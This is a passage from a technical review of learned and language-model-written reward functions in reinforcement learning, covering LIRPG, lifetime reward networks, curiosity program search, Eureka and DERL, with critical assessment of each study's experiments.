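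However, the comparison gave LIRPG an advantage in tuning. Zheng and colleagues kept A2C at its default settings, but for LIRPG they tried six values of the weight $\lambda$ on each game, along with four values of another setting, and reported the best results. If the learned reward had no effect and scores differed only by luck, the best of six settings would still beat the baseline on any one game with probability 6/7, and on all 15 games with probability (6/7)¹⁵, or about 10%. With all 24 combinations, the chance of winning on all 15 games rises to about 54%. Winning on every game is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the size of the gains on nine games matters more.

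The intrinsic reward can still matter even though its weights were small. The reward network's output lies between −1 and 1, so at the largest weight it can add at most 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant 0.05 per step gives a discounted total of 5, whereas the extrinsic reward for any one step was clipped to at most 1.

In the second set of experiments, agents learned to move five simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To make the task harder, Zheng and colleagues delivered the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The agent received an intrinsic reward at every step, so it could learn sooner which movements helped. They combined LIRPG with PPO instead of A2C, and averaged ten runs of one million steps each.

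With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the five bodies and did worse on the four-legged Ant. This test is fairer than the Atari one because LIRPG used the same settings for every body, while the bonus it was compared with, a reward for staying alive, was tuned for each. LIRPG still beat that bonus on four bodies and matched it on HalfCheetah.

Zheng and colleagues then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, while LIRPG kept adjusting that reward to raise extrinsic return. The policy therefore received information about the task only through the intrinsic reward. It did about as well as the policy trained on both rewards for three of the five bodies, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, since it gives the agent no reason to move forward.

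The weighting of the two rewards makes this result less surprising. In all the MuJoCo experiments, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the extrinsic reward by 0.01 and the intrinsic reward by 1, so the intrinsic reward could easily dominate the sum even when the policy trained on both.

To see what the Atari reward functions had learned, the researchers took one good run per game, stopped all learning, and recorded 100,000 more steps. The intrinsic reward for most actions varied considerably during play, so the function had learned more than a fixed reward for each action. Agents tended to choose the actions with higher average intrinsic reward. These observations don't show which game events the function rewards.

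### What the reviewers doubted

One of the three reviewers of Zheng and colleagues' paper for the 2018 NIPS conference found the theoretical support weak and the derivation of the reward update "hardly convincing", and noted that the paper did not explain a case where the method did worse. The reviewer also asked for a simple thought experiment or simulation to show how the learned reward helps. The two-action example is a small one, in which the bonus acts much like a larger step size.

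Another reviewer questioned how new the idea was and asked for a comparison with a method that uses another kind of intrinsic reward. The published paper compares the learned reward only with the constant bonus for staying alive, so it can't show whether learning a reward works better than, for example, hand-designing one for curiosity. The reviewer also asked why the paper used those 15 games. Zheng and colleagues say they chose games on which A2C did well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. The gains may therefore not carry over to other games.

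A third reviewer asked whether importance sampling could make the gradient too large. If an update greatly raises the probability of a rare action, the ratio in the formula does become large. Zheng and colleagues limit the size of the reward function's gradient, which prevents extreme updates but doesn't make the estimate accurate.

### The effects that one update leaves out

*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) compares the reward's parameters to hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm. Researchers usually fit a model to training data and then adjust the hyperparameters to improve its results on separate validation data. In this comparison, the intrinsic return corresponds to the training score and the extrinsic return to the validation score.

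They derive the full gradient for this problem, and LIRPG computes one part of it. LIRPG leaves out the effect of earlier values of the reward function on the current $\theta$. In the two-action example, adding a small constant bonus throughout the first two updates would change $\theta$ by about 0.49 per unit of bonus. LIRPG includes only the effect through the second update, about 0.25.

LIRPG looks only one update ahead, which can also make its reward function short-sighted. Suppose a detour would lead the agent to a large extrinsic reward, but only after many more updates. Until the agent finds that reward, the detour slightly lowers its extrinsic return, so LIRPG reduces any bonus for taking it. A method that trains the reward function over whole lifetimes can credit the bonus for the later discovery.

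Zhang and colleagues feed part of the reward network's parameters into the policy network, where these parameters control the scale and offset of a layer. During training they add noise to the reward parameters, so the policy learns to respond to a range of similar reward functions. The outer loop then follows the gradient through this connection instead of differentiating through the policy's updates. They also add a term that keeps the total intrinsic reward close to the total extrinsic reward.

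On standard MuJoCo tasks without delayed rewards, this method reached higher final scores than PPO or LIRPG, though it sometimes improved more slowly at first. LIRPG did not improve on PPO's final scores and was sometimes unstable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best when rewards are sparse. They object to the delayed tasks in the 2018 experiments because the agent still receives a reward at regular intervals, whereas in most tasks with sparse rewards it must make major progress to receive one.

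Their result is weaker evidence for learned rewards than it seems. The reward parameters also feed into the policy, so changing them to raise extrinsic return immediately changes how the agent acts. This makes them work partly as extra policy parameters trained directly on the extrinsic reward. In a test on Hopper, using only the gradient through this direct connection worked better than combining it with the gradients through the policy's updates. The improvement may therefore come more from the direct connection than from a better intrinsic reward.

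### Matching the directions of two gradients

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, start from two imaginary agents with the same policy, one that learns from the extrinsic reward and one that learns from the intrinsic reward. Each agent's policy gradient is the direction in which its reward pushes the policy, which they call its motivation. Their method adjusts the intrinsic reward to reduce the angle between the two directions. It maximises

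$$z_{ex}\cdot z_{in} - \beta\,\lVert z_{in}\rVert$$

where $z_{ex}$ and $z_{in}$ are the two policy gradients. The product is large when they point the same way, and the second term stops the method from merely making the intrinsic gradient longer. Here $\beta$ is the weight of that term, not a step size.

The product term gives almost the same update as LIRPG, though Wang and colleagues present their method as a simpler alternative to the meta-gradient. The main difference is that they measure the extrinsic gradient at the current policy, while LIRPG measures it at the updated one. In the two-action example, their product would give the bonus a first gradient of $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ instead of LIRPG's 0.0615.

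The more important difference is that a person supplies a list of events, such as eating and drinking, and the method learns only how much reward to give for each. In a 5 by 5 version of Hungry-Thirsty, it learned to reward drinking about as much as eating, although only eating earned extrinsic reward. On three small grid worlds and two MuJoCo tasks, it did better than LIRPG, plain PPO, potential-based shaping and a bonus for rare events.

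The list of events may explain much of this advantage. In the Hopper task, the environment withheld all extrinsic reward until the end of the episode. But Wang and colleagues defined the events as eleven ranges of the original reward, so at every step the method had access to the range the hidden reward fell into, and it only had to learn that higher ranges were better.

### When extrinsic reward is rare

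All of these methods need some extrinsic reward to work with. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, show how quickly the gradient disappears. If the agent receives a positive reward on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, the policy gradient is no larger than

$$\frac{\epsilon\, R_{\max}\, \kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\kappa$ limits the gradient of the log-probabilities. LIRPG's meta-gradient contains the extrinsic policy gradient as a factor, so it shrinks too. An agent that never finds any extrinsic reward learns nothing about which intrinsic rewards would help it.

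Cho and Tran keep the intrinsic rewards fixed and learn a better starting policy. Their method, IRPO, makes several copies of a base policy and trains each for five updates on a different intrinsic reward. These rewards encourage the copies to spread out through the environment. IRPO then measures each copy's extrinsic gradient and passes it back through the five updates to the base policy, giving more weight to copies that earned more. The base policy gradually becomes one that five intrinsic updates can turn into a policy with high extrinsic return.

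That point may itself be a poor policy. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, the policy has one parameter. Extrinsic return is highest when the parameter is 0, and intrinsic return is highest when it is −2. If each intrinsic update covers a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, the parameter has to start at about 4.1 to reach 0 after five updates. The agent therefore uses the policy it has after the updates rather than the base policy.

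On nine maze and robot tasks with sparse rewards, IRPO had the best final results on seven and tied with one or two other methods on the other two. Two updates per copy led to too little exploration, while ten used more experience without improving the final result. Replacing the backward pass with importance sampling worked badly. This fits the concern about LIRPG's estimate, because five updates can change a policy far more than one can.

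Cho and Tran also tried intrinsic rewards from a neural network with random parameters. Performance fell in one maze. In another, it stayed about the same but varied more between runs. At least in the second maze, adapting the starting policy to the reward made up for the reward having nothing to do with the task.

### Other learners, unstable gradients and new environments

LIRPG's formulas require the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities, so they don't apply directly to an agent that picks actions from a table of values. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts from a similar meta-gradient and simplifies it to remove this term. The resulting method, EXPLORS, requires only a record of the agent's behavior, so it can train rewards for any kind of reinforcement learner.

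A gradient can also adjust rewards that people have already written. The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues that learns how much weight to give a supplied shaping reward in each situation. If that reward is misleading, the outer loop can reduce its weight. Gupta and colleagues later extended this approach from the weights to the reward function itself. They also found settings where potential-based shaping greatly harmed performance.

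Other recent work assumes that the inner loop finishes before each outer-loop update. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026), the outer loop differentiates the performance of the policy that is optimal for the current reward. To do this, it estimates the discounted sum of the reward's gradient over time, using a Q-learning procedure with this gradient in place of the reward. PGRD's recursion computes a similar sum from a model.

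Assuming that the inner loop finishes changes the purpose of the learned reward. In the two-action example, an agent trained to completion on the designer's reward would always choose the first action, so a bonus could not raise its extrinsic return. The bonus is useful under LIRPG only because the policy is still learning. A bonus can still help somewhat under the 2026 method, because that method defines the optimal policy with an extra term that favours randomness.

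Gradients through a learner can also become extremely large. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) study an outer learner that has to infer the inner learner's reward from behaviour. The outer learner can't tell from behaviour whether that reward includes potential-based shaping, and a wrong guess biases the outer gradient. They prove that the bias cancels when rewards are linear in their features and the outer learner combines estimates from sufficiently varied environments. In their experiments, a method that knew the true reward sometimes got stuck in poor local optima where small changes in the reward had large effects. Their method avoided these because it cut the gradient calculation short.

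Researchers still use LIRPG and have to choose its weight by hand. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one team trained groups of cooperating agents on a weighted sum of extrinsic reward, a LIRPG reward and a novelty bonus. They searched over weights that added up to 1, and the best combination gave two of the rewards 0.495 each and the remaining one 0.01.

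LIRPG also evaluates a reward function on the same episodes that the policy has just learned from, so it doesn't test whether the reward would help in an environment the agent has not seen. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds out some environments for this test. The agent learns from the shaped reward in the training environments, and an evolutionary outer loop scores that reward by how well the resulting policy does in the held-out ones.

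## Rewards learned over many lifetimes

LIRPG is limited because it optimizes the intrinsic reward for its effect on only the next policy update. Zheng and colleagues (2020) instead train a single reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a policy with random parameters, which learns from the intrinsic reward alone. At the end of the lifetime, the policy is discarded and only the reward function carries over to the next one. Like LIRPG, the method uses a meta-gradient, because the reward function is a neural network with too many possible settings for an exhaustive search.

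### A reward function with a memory

The reward comes from a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal memory and updates it at every step. Its input is the agent's whole history of states, actions, and extrinsic rewards, with a marker for the end of each episode. The policy has no such memory and picks each action from the current state, so whatever it learned in earlier episodes has to be in its parameters.

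Suppose the agent discovers in its first episode that some object is worthless. In the second episode, the reward network, unlike the policy, still has access to this information and can give less reward for that object from then on. The reward for the same act in the same place can therefore change during a lifetime.

### The lifetime objective and the missing future

Write $\eta$ for the parameters of the reward network, $\theta_0$ for a random initial policy and $\mathcal{T}$ for a task. The outer loop maximises

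$$J(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[G^{life}\big],\qquad G^{life}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r^{ex}_{t+1}$$

where $\tau$ is the agent's history and $T$ is the number of steps in its lifetime. This is the definition of the optimal reward function, with the discounted extrinsic reward of a whole life as the fitness. The discount factor in the experiments is again 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. The sum runs across the boundaries between episodes, but it gives little weight to the distant future.

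The gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,G^{life}_t\;\nabla_{\theta_t}\log\pi_{\theta_t}(a_t\mid s_t)\;\nabla_\eta\theta_t\,\big]$$

The first factor is the extrinsic return after the action, in the current episode and later ones. The last factor comes from applying the chain rule through the policy's updates, as in LIRPG.

An exact calculation would go back through every policy update since the start of the life, and there can be thousands, but Zheng and colleagues go back through only five. In their smallest world, each update uses four steps of experience, so five updates cover just 20 steps, and most consequences of a reward come later than that.

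A lifetime value function stands in for the missing future. It is a second recurrent network with the same inputs, and it estimates how much extrinsic return the agent will collect in the rest of its life. The method adds this estimate, $V_\phi$, to the $n$ rewards it has observed:

$$G^{life}_t\approx\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k}\,r^{ex}_{t+k+1}+\gamma^{n}\,V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

It then trains $V_\phi$ by moving each estimate towards this sum. The estimate depends on the history, so it can reflect what the agent has discovered. If an intrinsic reward leads the agent to try an unfamiliar object that turns out to be valuable, the estimate rises at once and the intrinsic reward gets the credit.

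The value function only partly corrects for truncating the gradient. It accounts for what the agent's recent actions will lead to later, but the gradient still omits how a reward changes the policy's parameters beyond the next five updates.

### Four tasks on a grid

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each of four tasks.

| Task | Episodes per lifetime | Longest episode | What the agent has to find out |
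|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 steps | where an invisible goal is |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 steps | what three objects are worth |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 steps | what three locked boxes are worth |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 steps | which object is best now |

The paper compares agents trained on the learned reward with agents trained on the extrinsic reward to maximise either episode return or lifetime return. Another baseline adds a bonus for rarely visited states to the extrinsic reward, and another adds ICM, a curiosity bonus based on a network's error in predicting the effects of the agent's actions. The paper presents the results as learning curves averaged over 30 runs and gives almost no numerical scores.

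In Empty Rooms, the goal is one square in four connected rooms, and its location changes only between lifetimes. New agents learned faster from the learned reward than from the extrinsic reward or the bonus for rare states. Until the agent found the goal, the network rewarded it for going to places it had not yet visited. After that, the network rewarded it for returning to the goal and stopped rewarding exploration, since every lifetime in training had exactly one goal. Both hand-designed bonuses continued to reward exploration after the agent found the goal, which slowed it down.

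This reward for novelty emerged from training because visiting new squares raised the extrinsic return, whereas Singh and colleagues wrote the novelty feature in their foraging experiment by hand.

Random ABC is a 5 by 5 room with three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches any of them. In each lifetime, A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent with only one episode should go to C. But A is worth more than C in 37.5% of lifetimes. An agent that tries A, then C, and returns to the better one for the remaining 48 episodes earns an average total of 19.25, against 12.5 for an agent that always goes to C. Zheng and colleagues programmed this strategy by hand as an upper bound, and agents with the learned reward came close to it. The learned reward for B was negative throughout.

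In Key-Box, the three values are in boxes that the agent can open only after it picks up a key. The key has no value to the designer, like the water in Hungry-Thirsty. All positions change in every episode, which gives more than three billion possible states. Agents with the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally.

In Non-stationary ABC, objects A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than the baselines did. The swaps come at the same points in every lifetime, so a reward network with a memory can predict them. A few episodes before a swap, the network began to give negative reward for going to the object that still earned the most under the designer's reward. This made the policy more random and therefore quicker to change.

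The baselines carry nothing from one lifetime to the next, so these comparisons are between reward functions trained over many lifetimes and agents that start with no information about the tasks. The method updated each reward network 200,000 times and ran 64 lifetimes in parallel. For Random ABC, that comes to about 256 million steps, or at least half a million lifetimes, to help agents that live for at most 500 steps.

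### Removing the memory or the long view

Zheng and colleagues also trained reward networks that received only the current step as input, and agents did much worse with them on all four tasks. A network without memory can still store what holds in every lifetime, for instance that B is bad or that the key comes first, but it cannot adjust its reward for A depending on whether A has turned out well in the current lifetime.

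In another variant, the outer loop maximised the return of a single episode. This hurt performance on the three tasks with objects, but apparently not on Empty Rooms. In Random ABC, an agent that tries A instead of C gives up 0.25 on average in that episode, so an outer loop that counts one episode at a time learns to discourage trying A. Empty Rooms has no such conflict, because finding the goal sooner also improves the current episode's return.

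### Giving the reward to a different learner

A designer could also use this much training experience to train a policy. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with two that do this, MAML and RL². MAML learns initial policy parameters from which an agent can adapt to a new task in a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy whose memory spans the whole lifetime.

RL² did better than the learned reward on the tasks it trained on. Agents with MAML or RL² performed well from the first episode because they had already learned to move around the grid. An agent with the learned reward started from random behaviour, but it eventually overtook MAML and did about as well as RL².

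The ranking changed when the researchers altered the agent in Random ABC. They first swapped left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the learned reward, but MAML and RL² performed poorly because their policies depended on the old meanings of the actions. Next, the researchers added four diagonal moves. They also gave the reward to Q-learning agents, although the reward network had trained only with actor-critic agents, which combine a policy gradient with a value function. The reward was useful in these last two tests, and it is unclear how anyone would transfer a MAML or RL² policy to either.

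The swapped-actions test is less impressive than it looks. An agent that starts with a random policy hasn't yet learned what its actions do, so the swap wouldn't affect it even with the plain extrinsic reward. RL² wasn't trained with swapped actions, and might have learned to detect them if it had been. The more informative finding is that the reward network still gave useful rewards, though its inputs include the agent's actions and it could have come to rely on them. Zheng and colleagues explain that the network rewards changes of state instead. On a grid, the next state shows what the last action did, so the action itself adds little information. Where the state shows less, a learned reward might depend on the actions and transfer badly to an agent with different ones.

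Evidence is mixed on whether learned rewards work with other learning algorithms. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes reward networks that were trained by an evolutionary method with one algorithm, such as Q-learning, and then used with another, such as the related SARSA. The new agents learned efficiently, but in two of the environments, some kinds of reward network first led agents to a good policy and then made it worse.

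### Knowledge of what to do and how to do it

Based on their transfer tests, Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward captures "what" the agent should strive to do, and a policy captures "how" it should behave. Knowledge of what to do takes effect slowly, because the agent has to learn from it first, but it still applies when the agent's actions or algorithm change. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that a reward is generally the better place to store knowledge.

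In Key-Box, for example, the network stores the fact that the key comes first, and each agent learns for itself how to walk to the key.

But a reward function can also hold knowledge of how to do something, rather than what to do. Sorg and colleagues' formula for planners, given earlier, turns any table of action preferences into a reward function that reproduces it, and such a reward function holds only knowledge of how. The negative reward before a swap in Non-stationary ABC is also hard to count as knowledge of what to do, because the designer doesn't want the agent to strive to be unsure. The penalty helps because this learner is slow to abandon a policy it is certain of, and a learner that could switch at once would only lose reward because of it. The rewards that Booth and colleagues call overfit to their learner are a similar case.

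The distinction is most useful for describing what a reward function responds to. If the function's output depends only on the situations the agent brings about, a different agent can reach those situations in its own way. The Random ABC network appears to work like this, but the training method does not guarantee it.

### Treating the source of reward as an agent

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, avoid the meta-gradient by treating the reward network as a reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives the policy, and its own reward is the extrinsic return the policy then obtains. The policy, including how it learns, is part of this agent's environment.

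At each step the network outputs a bell curve over possible rewards, and the method draws one at random. If the policy later does better than expected, training makes similar rewards more likely in similar circumstances. In its simplest form, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\eta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G^{life}_t\;\nabla_\eta\log p_\eta\big(r^{in}_t\mid\tau_t\big)\Big]$$

where $p_\eta$ is the probability density of the chosen reward given the history. The factor $\nabla_\eta\theta_t$ is gone, so the designer doesn't need to know how the policy learns.

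This makes complicated learners much easier to use. In the experiments, each policy update makes 64 passes over the data, each split into 16 batches, for a total of 1,024 small gradient steps. Computing a meta-gradient through one update would require backpropagating through all of those steps.

The drawback of the black-box method is noise. It estimates by trial and error how a single reward among thousands changes the policy, whereas a meta-gradient calculates this effect. Pappalardo and colleagues reduce the noise by ignoring any extrinsic return the policy earns before it has learned from that reward, since the reward cannot have caused that return.

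The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. The agent wasn't told where the target was, and each policy learned from only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts. At test time, the only extrinsic reward was a signal for success, and agents that learned directly from it made little or no progress. Agents with the learned reward succeeded far more often and also beat agents that learned from a detailed hand-designed reward.

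That second comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the outer loop had already used the detailed reward to train the network. The results for the learned reward also come from only three training runs. Still, success rates were as high for new target positions as for those used in training, so the network had not merely memorised the training positions.

After training on ten kinds of task, such as opening a door and pushing a puck, the learned reward still improved random policies on five new kinds, such as closing a door and pulling a lever, but success rates were considerably lower.

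Pappalardo and colleagues also trained a network to output advantages instead of rewards. An advantage is how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour, which a learner normally has to work out from rewards. Agents did slightly better with learned advantages than with learned rewards, although the difference was statistically significant only for pressing a button and for the ten training tasks. A reward function may therefore not be the best part of the learner to train.

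The 2024 paper includes no experiment comparing the black-box method with a meta-gradient. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that such comparisons were severely lacking across meta-learning, the study of methods that learn parts of the learning process.

### Curiosity as a short program

The reward networks described so far each accept input in only one format, so the grid network could not be connected to a robot arm. Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched for programs that work with any input. Each program combines at most seven operations, which can include small neural networks that learn during the agent's life. Only the program's structure carries over to a new environment, where the program builds networks of the right size and starts them with random weights.

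After the researchers removed duplicates and programs that could not work, about 52,000 remained. They tested half of these in a small grid world, scoring each program by how many different squares the agent visited. A model that predicted a program's score from its operations guided the search, which used 13 days of graphics-processor time spread over 32 processors. The researchers assumed that exploration was valuable, whereas in Empty Rooms visiting new squares was only a means to extrinsic reward.

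The best program, which Alet and colleagues call FAST, uses only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state it led to, so the network gradually imitates the policy. The reward is the difference between the network's predictions for the new state and the old one. The agent therefore gets the most reward by moving between states in which it tends to act differently. Alet and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this form of curiosity. Thirteen of the 16 best programs were variants of it.

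A second search, in a game about landing a spacecraft, looked for a way to combine the curiosity reward $i_t$ with the extrinsic reward. The winner was

$$\hat r_t=\frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r^{ex}_t}{1+i_t}$$

At the start of a life, when $t=0$, this equals $i_t$, and the extrinsic reward has no influence. By the end, it is almost exactly the extrinsic reward if $i_t$ is small.

Programs that explored the grid well usually did well in the landing game and Acrobot too. The team then tried the 16 best on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, where a lifetime lasts 500,000 steps instead of the grid's 2,500. The table gives a range of one standard deviation around each group's mean score.

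| Reward added | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly beat the uninformative rewards. They showed no statistically significant difference from the published methods, but with two trials per program, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

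### Learning the whole update rule

When only the reward is learned, people still design the rest of the learning algorithm. The method in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) learns much more of the algorithm. Its agents receive the ordinary reward from the environment, and a neural network determines how the policy should change in response. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and the same network determines what those predictions come to represent.

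Many agents, each in its own environment, learn with this shared rule, and a meta-gradient adjusts the rule to improve their performance. The researchers trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then tested it without further training on two unfamiliar collections of games and three-dimensional tasks. They added those collections to the training set for the second version, Disco103. They tested both versions on three more environments, including the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that the rule matches or beats the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks.

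Some of the learned predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how random the policy would soon become. These predictions may partly serve as an intrinsic reward, since they can change what the agent learns before any extrinsic reward arrives. But the rule doesn't produce a separate internal reward that a designer could inspect or pass to another algorithm, as Zheng's team passed theirs to Q-learning.

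### How far results on small grids carry

A small grid world can be enough to discover a general method. FAST was discovered in one and also worked on simulated robots. Metoyer recounts that Oh and colleagues had earlier discovered an update rule in toy environments that also worked on Atari games. In both cases, a way of learning carried over, and it contained nothing about keys, boxes or other particular objects.

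The 2020 reward networks differ in that their value comes from encoding specific facts about the training tasks: there is one goal, B is always bad, and the swap comes after 250 episodes. Zheng and colleagues present the experiments as proofs of concept and tested transfer only in Random ABC, with the room and the objects unchanged. The experiments are good evidence that a reward function can encode such facts, but they don't show how it would perform in a larger world where the facts are only roughly true.

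The reward function Metoyer found by search shows how a fact of this kind can fail in a slightly different world. It rewards the agent only for the first door or box it opens in each episode. That suited the two training tasks, where the agent follows a short chain from a key to a single door. The unfamiliar task has several closed doors. By the end of training, only 4 of 20 agents solved it reliably, compared with all 20 agents whose reward function specified the right key and door. Metoyer suspects that agents used up the reward on the wrong door, though he did not record which doors they opened.

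His remedy is to select rewards on tasks with different structures, so that the search cannot rely on every task having one door. The results of Oh and colleagues suggest that variety helps, since their rule improved as they added more environments and made them more diverse and complex. This required a system that could run hundreds of agents in parallel.

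## Reward functions written or tuned with language models

Since 2023, much of the work on reward programs has relied on language models. Because a language model has learned from a great deal of text and code, it can write a plausible reward function from a description of the task. It can also base its edits on information such as a record of what happened during training, whereas genetic programming edits reward functions at random.

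### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adopts Singh and colleagues' definition of the optimal reward function but also requires the reward function to be a program. Eureka scores the trained policy instead of the agent's whole lifetime, so fast learning raises the score only because training stops after a fixed number of steps.

The search goes as follows:

1. Give the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward code.
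2. Ask for 16 reward functions in Python. Each must return its separate terms, such as one for distance and one for rotation, as well as their total.
3. Train a policy on each reward function and score it on the task.
4. Keep the best reward function and write a "reward reflection", a text that lists the values of each term and of the task score at several points during training.
5. Show GPT-4 this reward function and the reflection, and ask for 16 improved versions.

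The reflection gives GPT-4 more information than the score does. For example, if one reward term stays flat throughout training, the policy is not responding to it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace that term.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, and trained 400 policies for each task in total. They used a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make policy learning up to 1,000 times faster.

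Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including walkers, a quadcopter and robot hands. The tasks came with reward functions written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed these rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

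The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmark's designers had tuned the settings to work well with them. But Eureka chose its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same score that was used to compare them with the human rewards. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of lucky runs.

The Eureka researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. When GPT-4 saw only task scores, without the reflection, the average normalised score on the nine-task collection fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on tasks with more complicated robots. Generating 32 rewards in one round worked less well than generating 16 in each of two rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka did worse but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of the nine tasks.

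Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones, and the correlation was lower on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively with the human reward yet produced much better policies than it did. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, Eureka improved on it regardless of its quality. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward.

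### Later searches for robot and game rewards

Eureka's successors change how the search generates, tests and selects rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 reward-design methods into one framework and compares six of them, using Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which evolves several small populations of rewards instead of keeping one winner, did best overall. The differences among the others were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

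The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and showing the model the last four turns of the search. Feedback on individual reward terms, the core of Eureka's reflection, showed no clear benefit. The 2023 result may still hold, because the later tasks were simpler and the newer model may need less help.

Feedback between rounds also mattered less than Eureka's ablation suggests. With a budget of 16 candidates, the number of search rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks, though a single round did worst on three harder tasks. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms, which may explain why they added little.

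Two methods that combine a few simple choices ranked first and second across 21 tasks. One has no access to the task score and uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to rate how fully a policy completes the task. This approach comes from *RDA* (2026), which replaces Eureka's numerical reflection with an analysis of pictures of the robot's behaviour.

Such judges allow a search for reward functions when nobody has written a task score. In a 2025 method for the racing game Gran Turismo, one model describes pairs of clips, another picks the better driver, and a person comments on the winner. The models' judgements replace a score written by the designer, so their mistakes affect which reward functions are kept.

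Other work tries to reduce the number of training runs. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation in three stages, only the last two of which use results from policy training. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a language-model agent devises a search strategy for each task, and reportedly finds good rewards more efficiently than searches that follow a fixed procedure. Eureka-style search now also serves as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) compares its system with a small version that uses GPT-6 Astra and tries two candidates in each of two rounds.

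### Learning a reward to train a language model

The trained agent can also be a language model. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the task's own success signal is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, searched for a better reward than this signal.

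DERL uses a small language model to write a reward formula that combines four simple scores. For tasks in simulated households and science laboratories, $g_1$ is 1 if the agent succeeds. The other three, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$, measure whether the agent's actions in the first, middle and last third of the attempt fit the labels it gave them. For mathematics, the scores check the answer and its format.

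In each round, the proposer writes eight formulas, and each formula trains one policy. The outer objective is the policy's success rate on held-out validation problems. If formula $\phi_i$ leads to success rate $v_i$, the proposer's update uses

$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\bar v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight success rates. Training makes formulas with positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. The proposer is therefore a reinforcement learning agent itself, like the reward network of Pappalardo and colleagues. In Eureka, by contrast, GPT-4 never changes, and results affect it only through the prompt.

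The table shows success rates in percent on test problems that the search never used. "New tasks" are types of task that were not in training. The mathematics rows are for policies trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. GSM8K contains grade-school problems.

| Test | Policies trained in search | Success signal alone | Average of the four scores | DERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, familiar tasks | 128 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
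| Household, new tasks | 128 | 29.7 | 30.5 | 65.0 |
| Science, familiar tasks | 40 | 21.1 | 37.9 | 47.7 |
| Science, new tasks | 40 | 10.9 | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| MATH | 64 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
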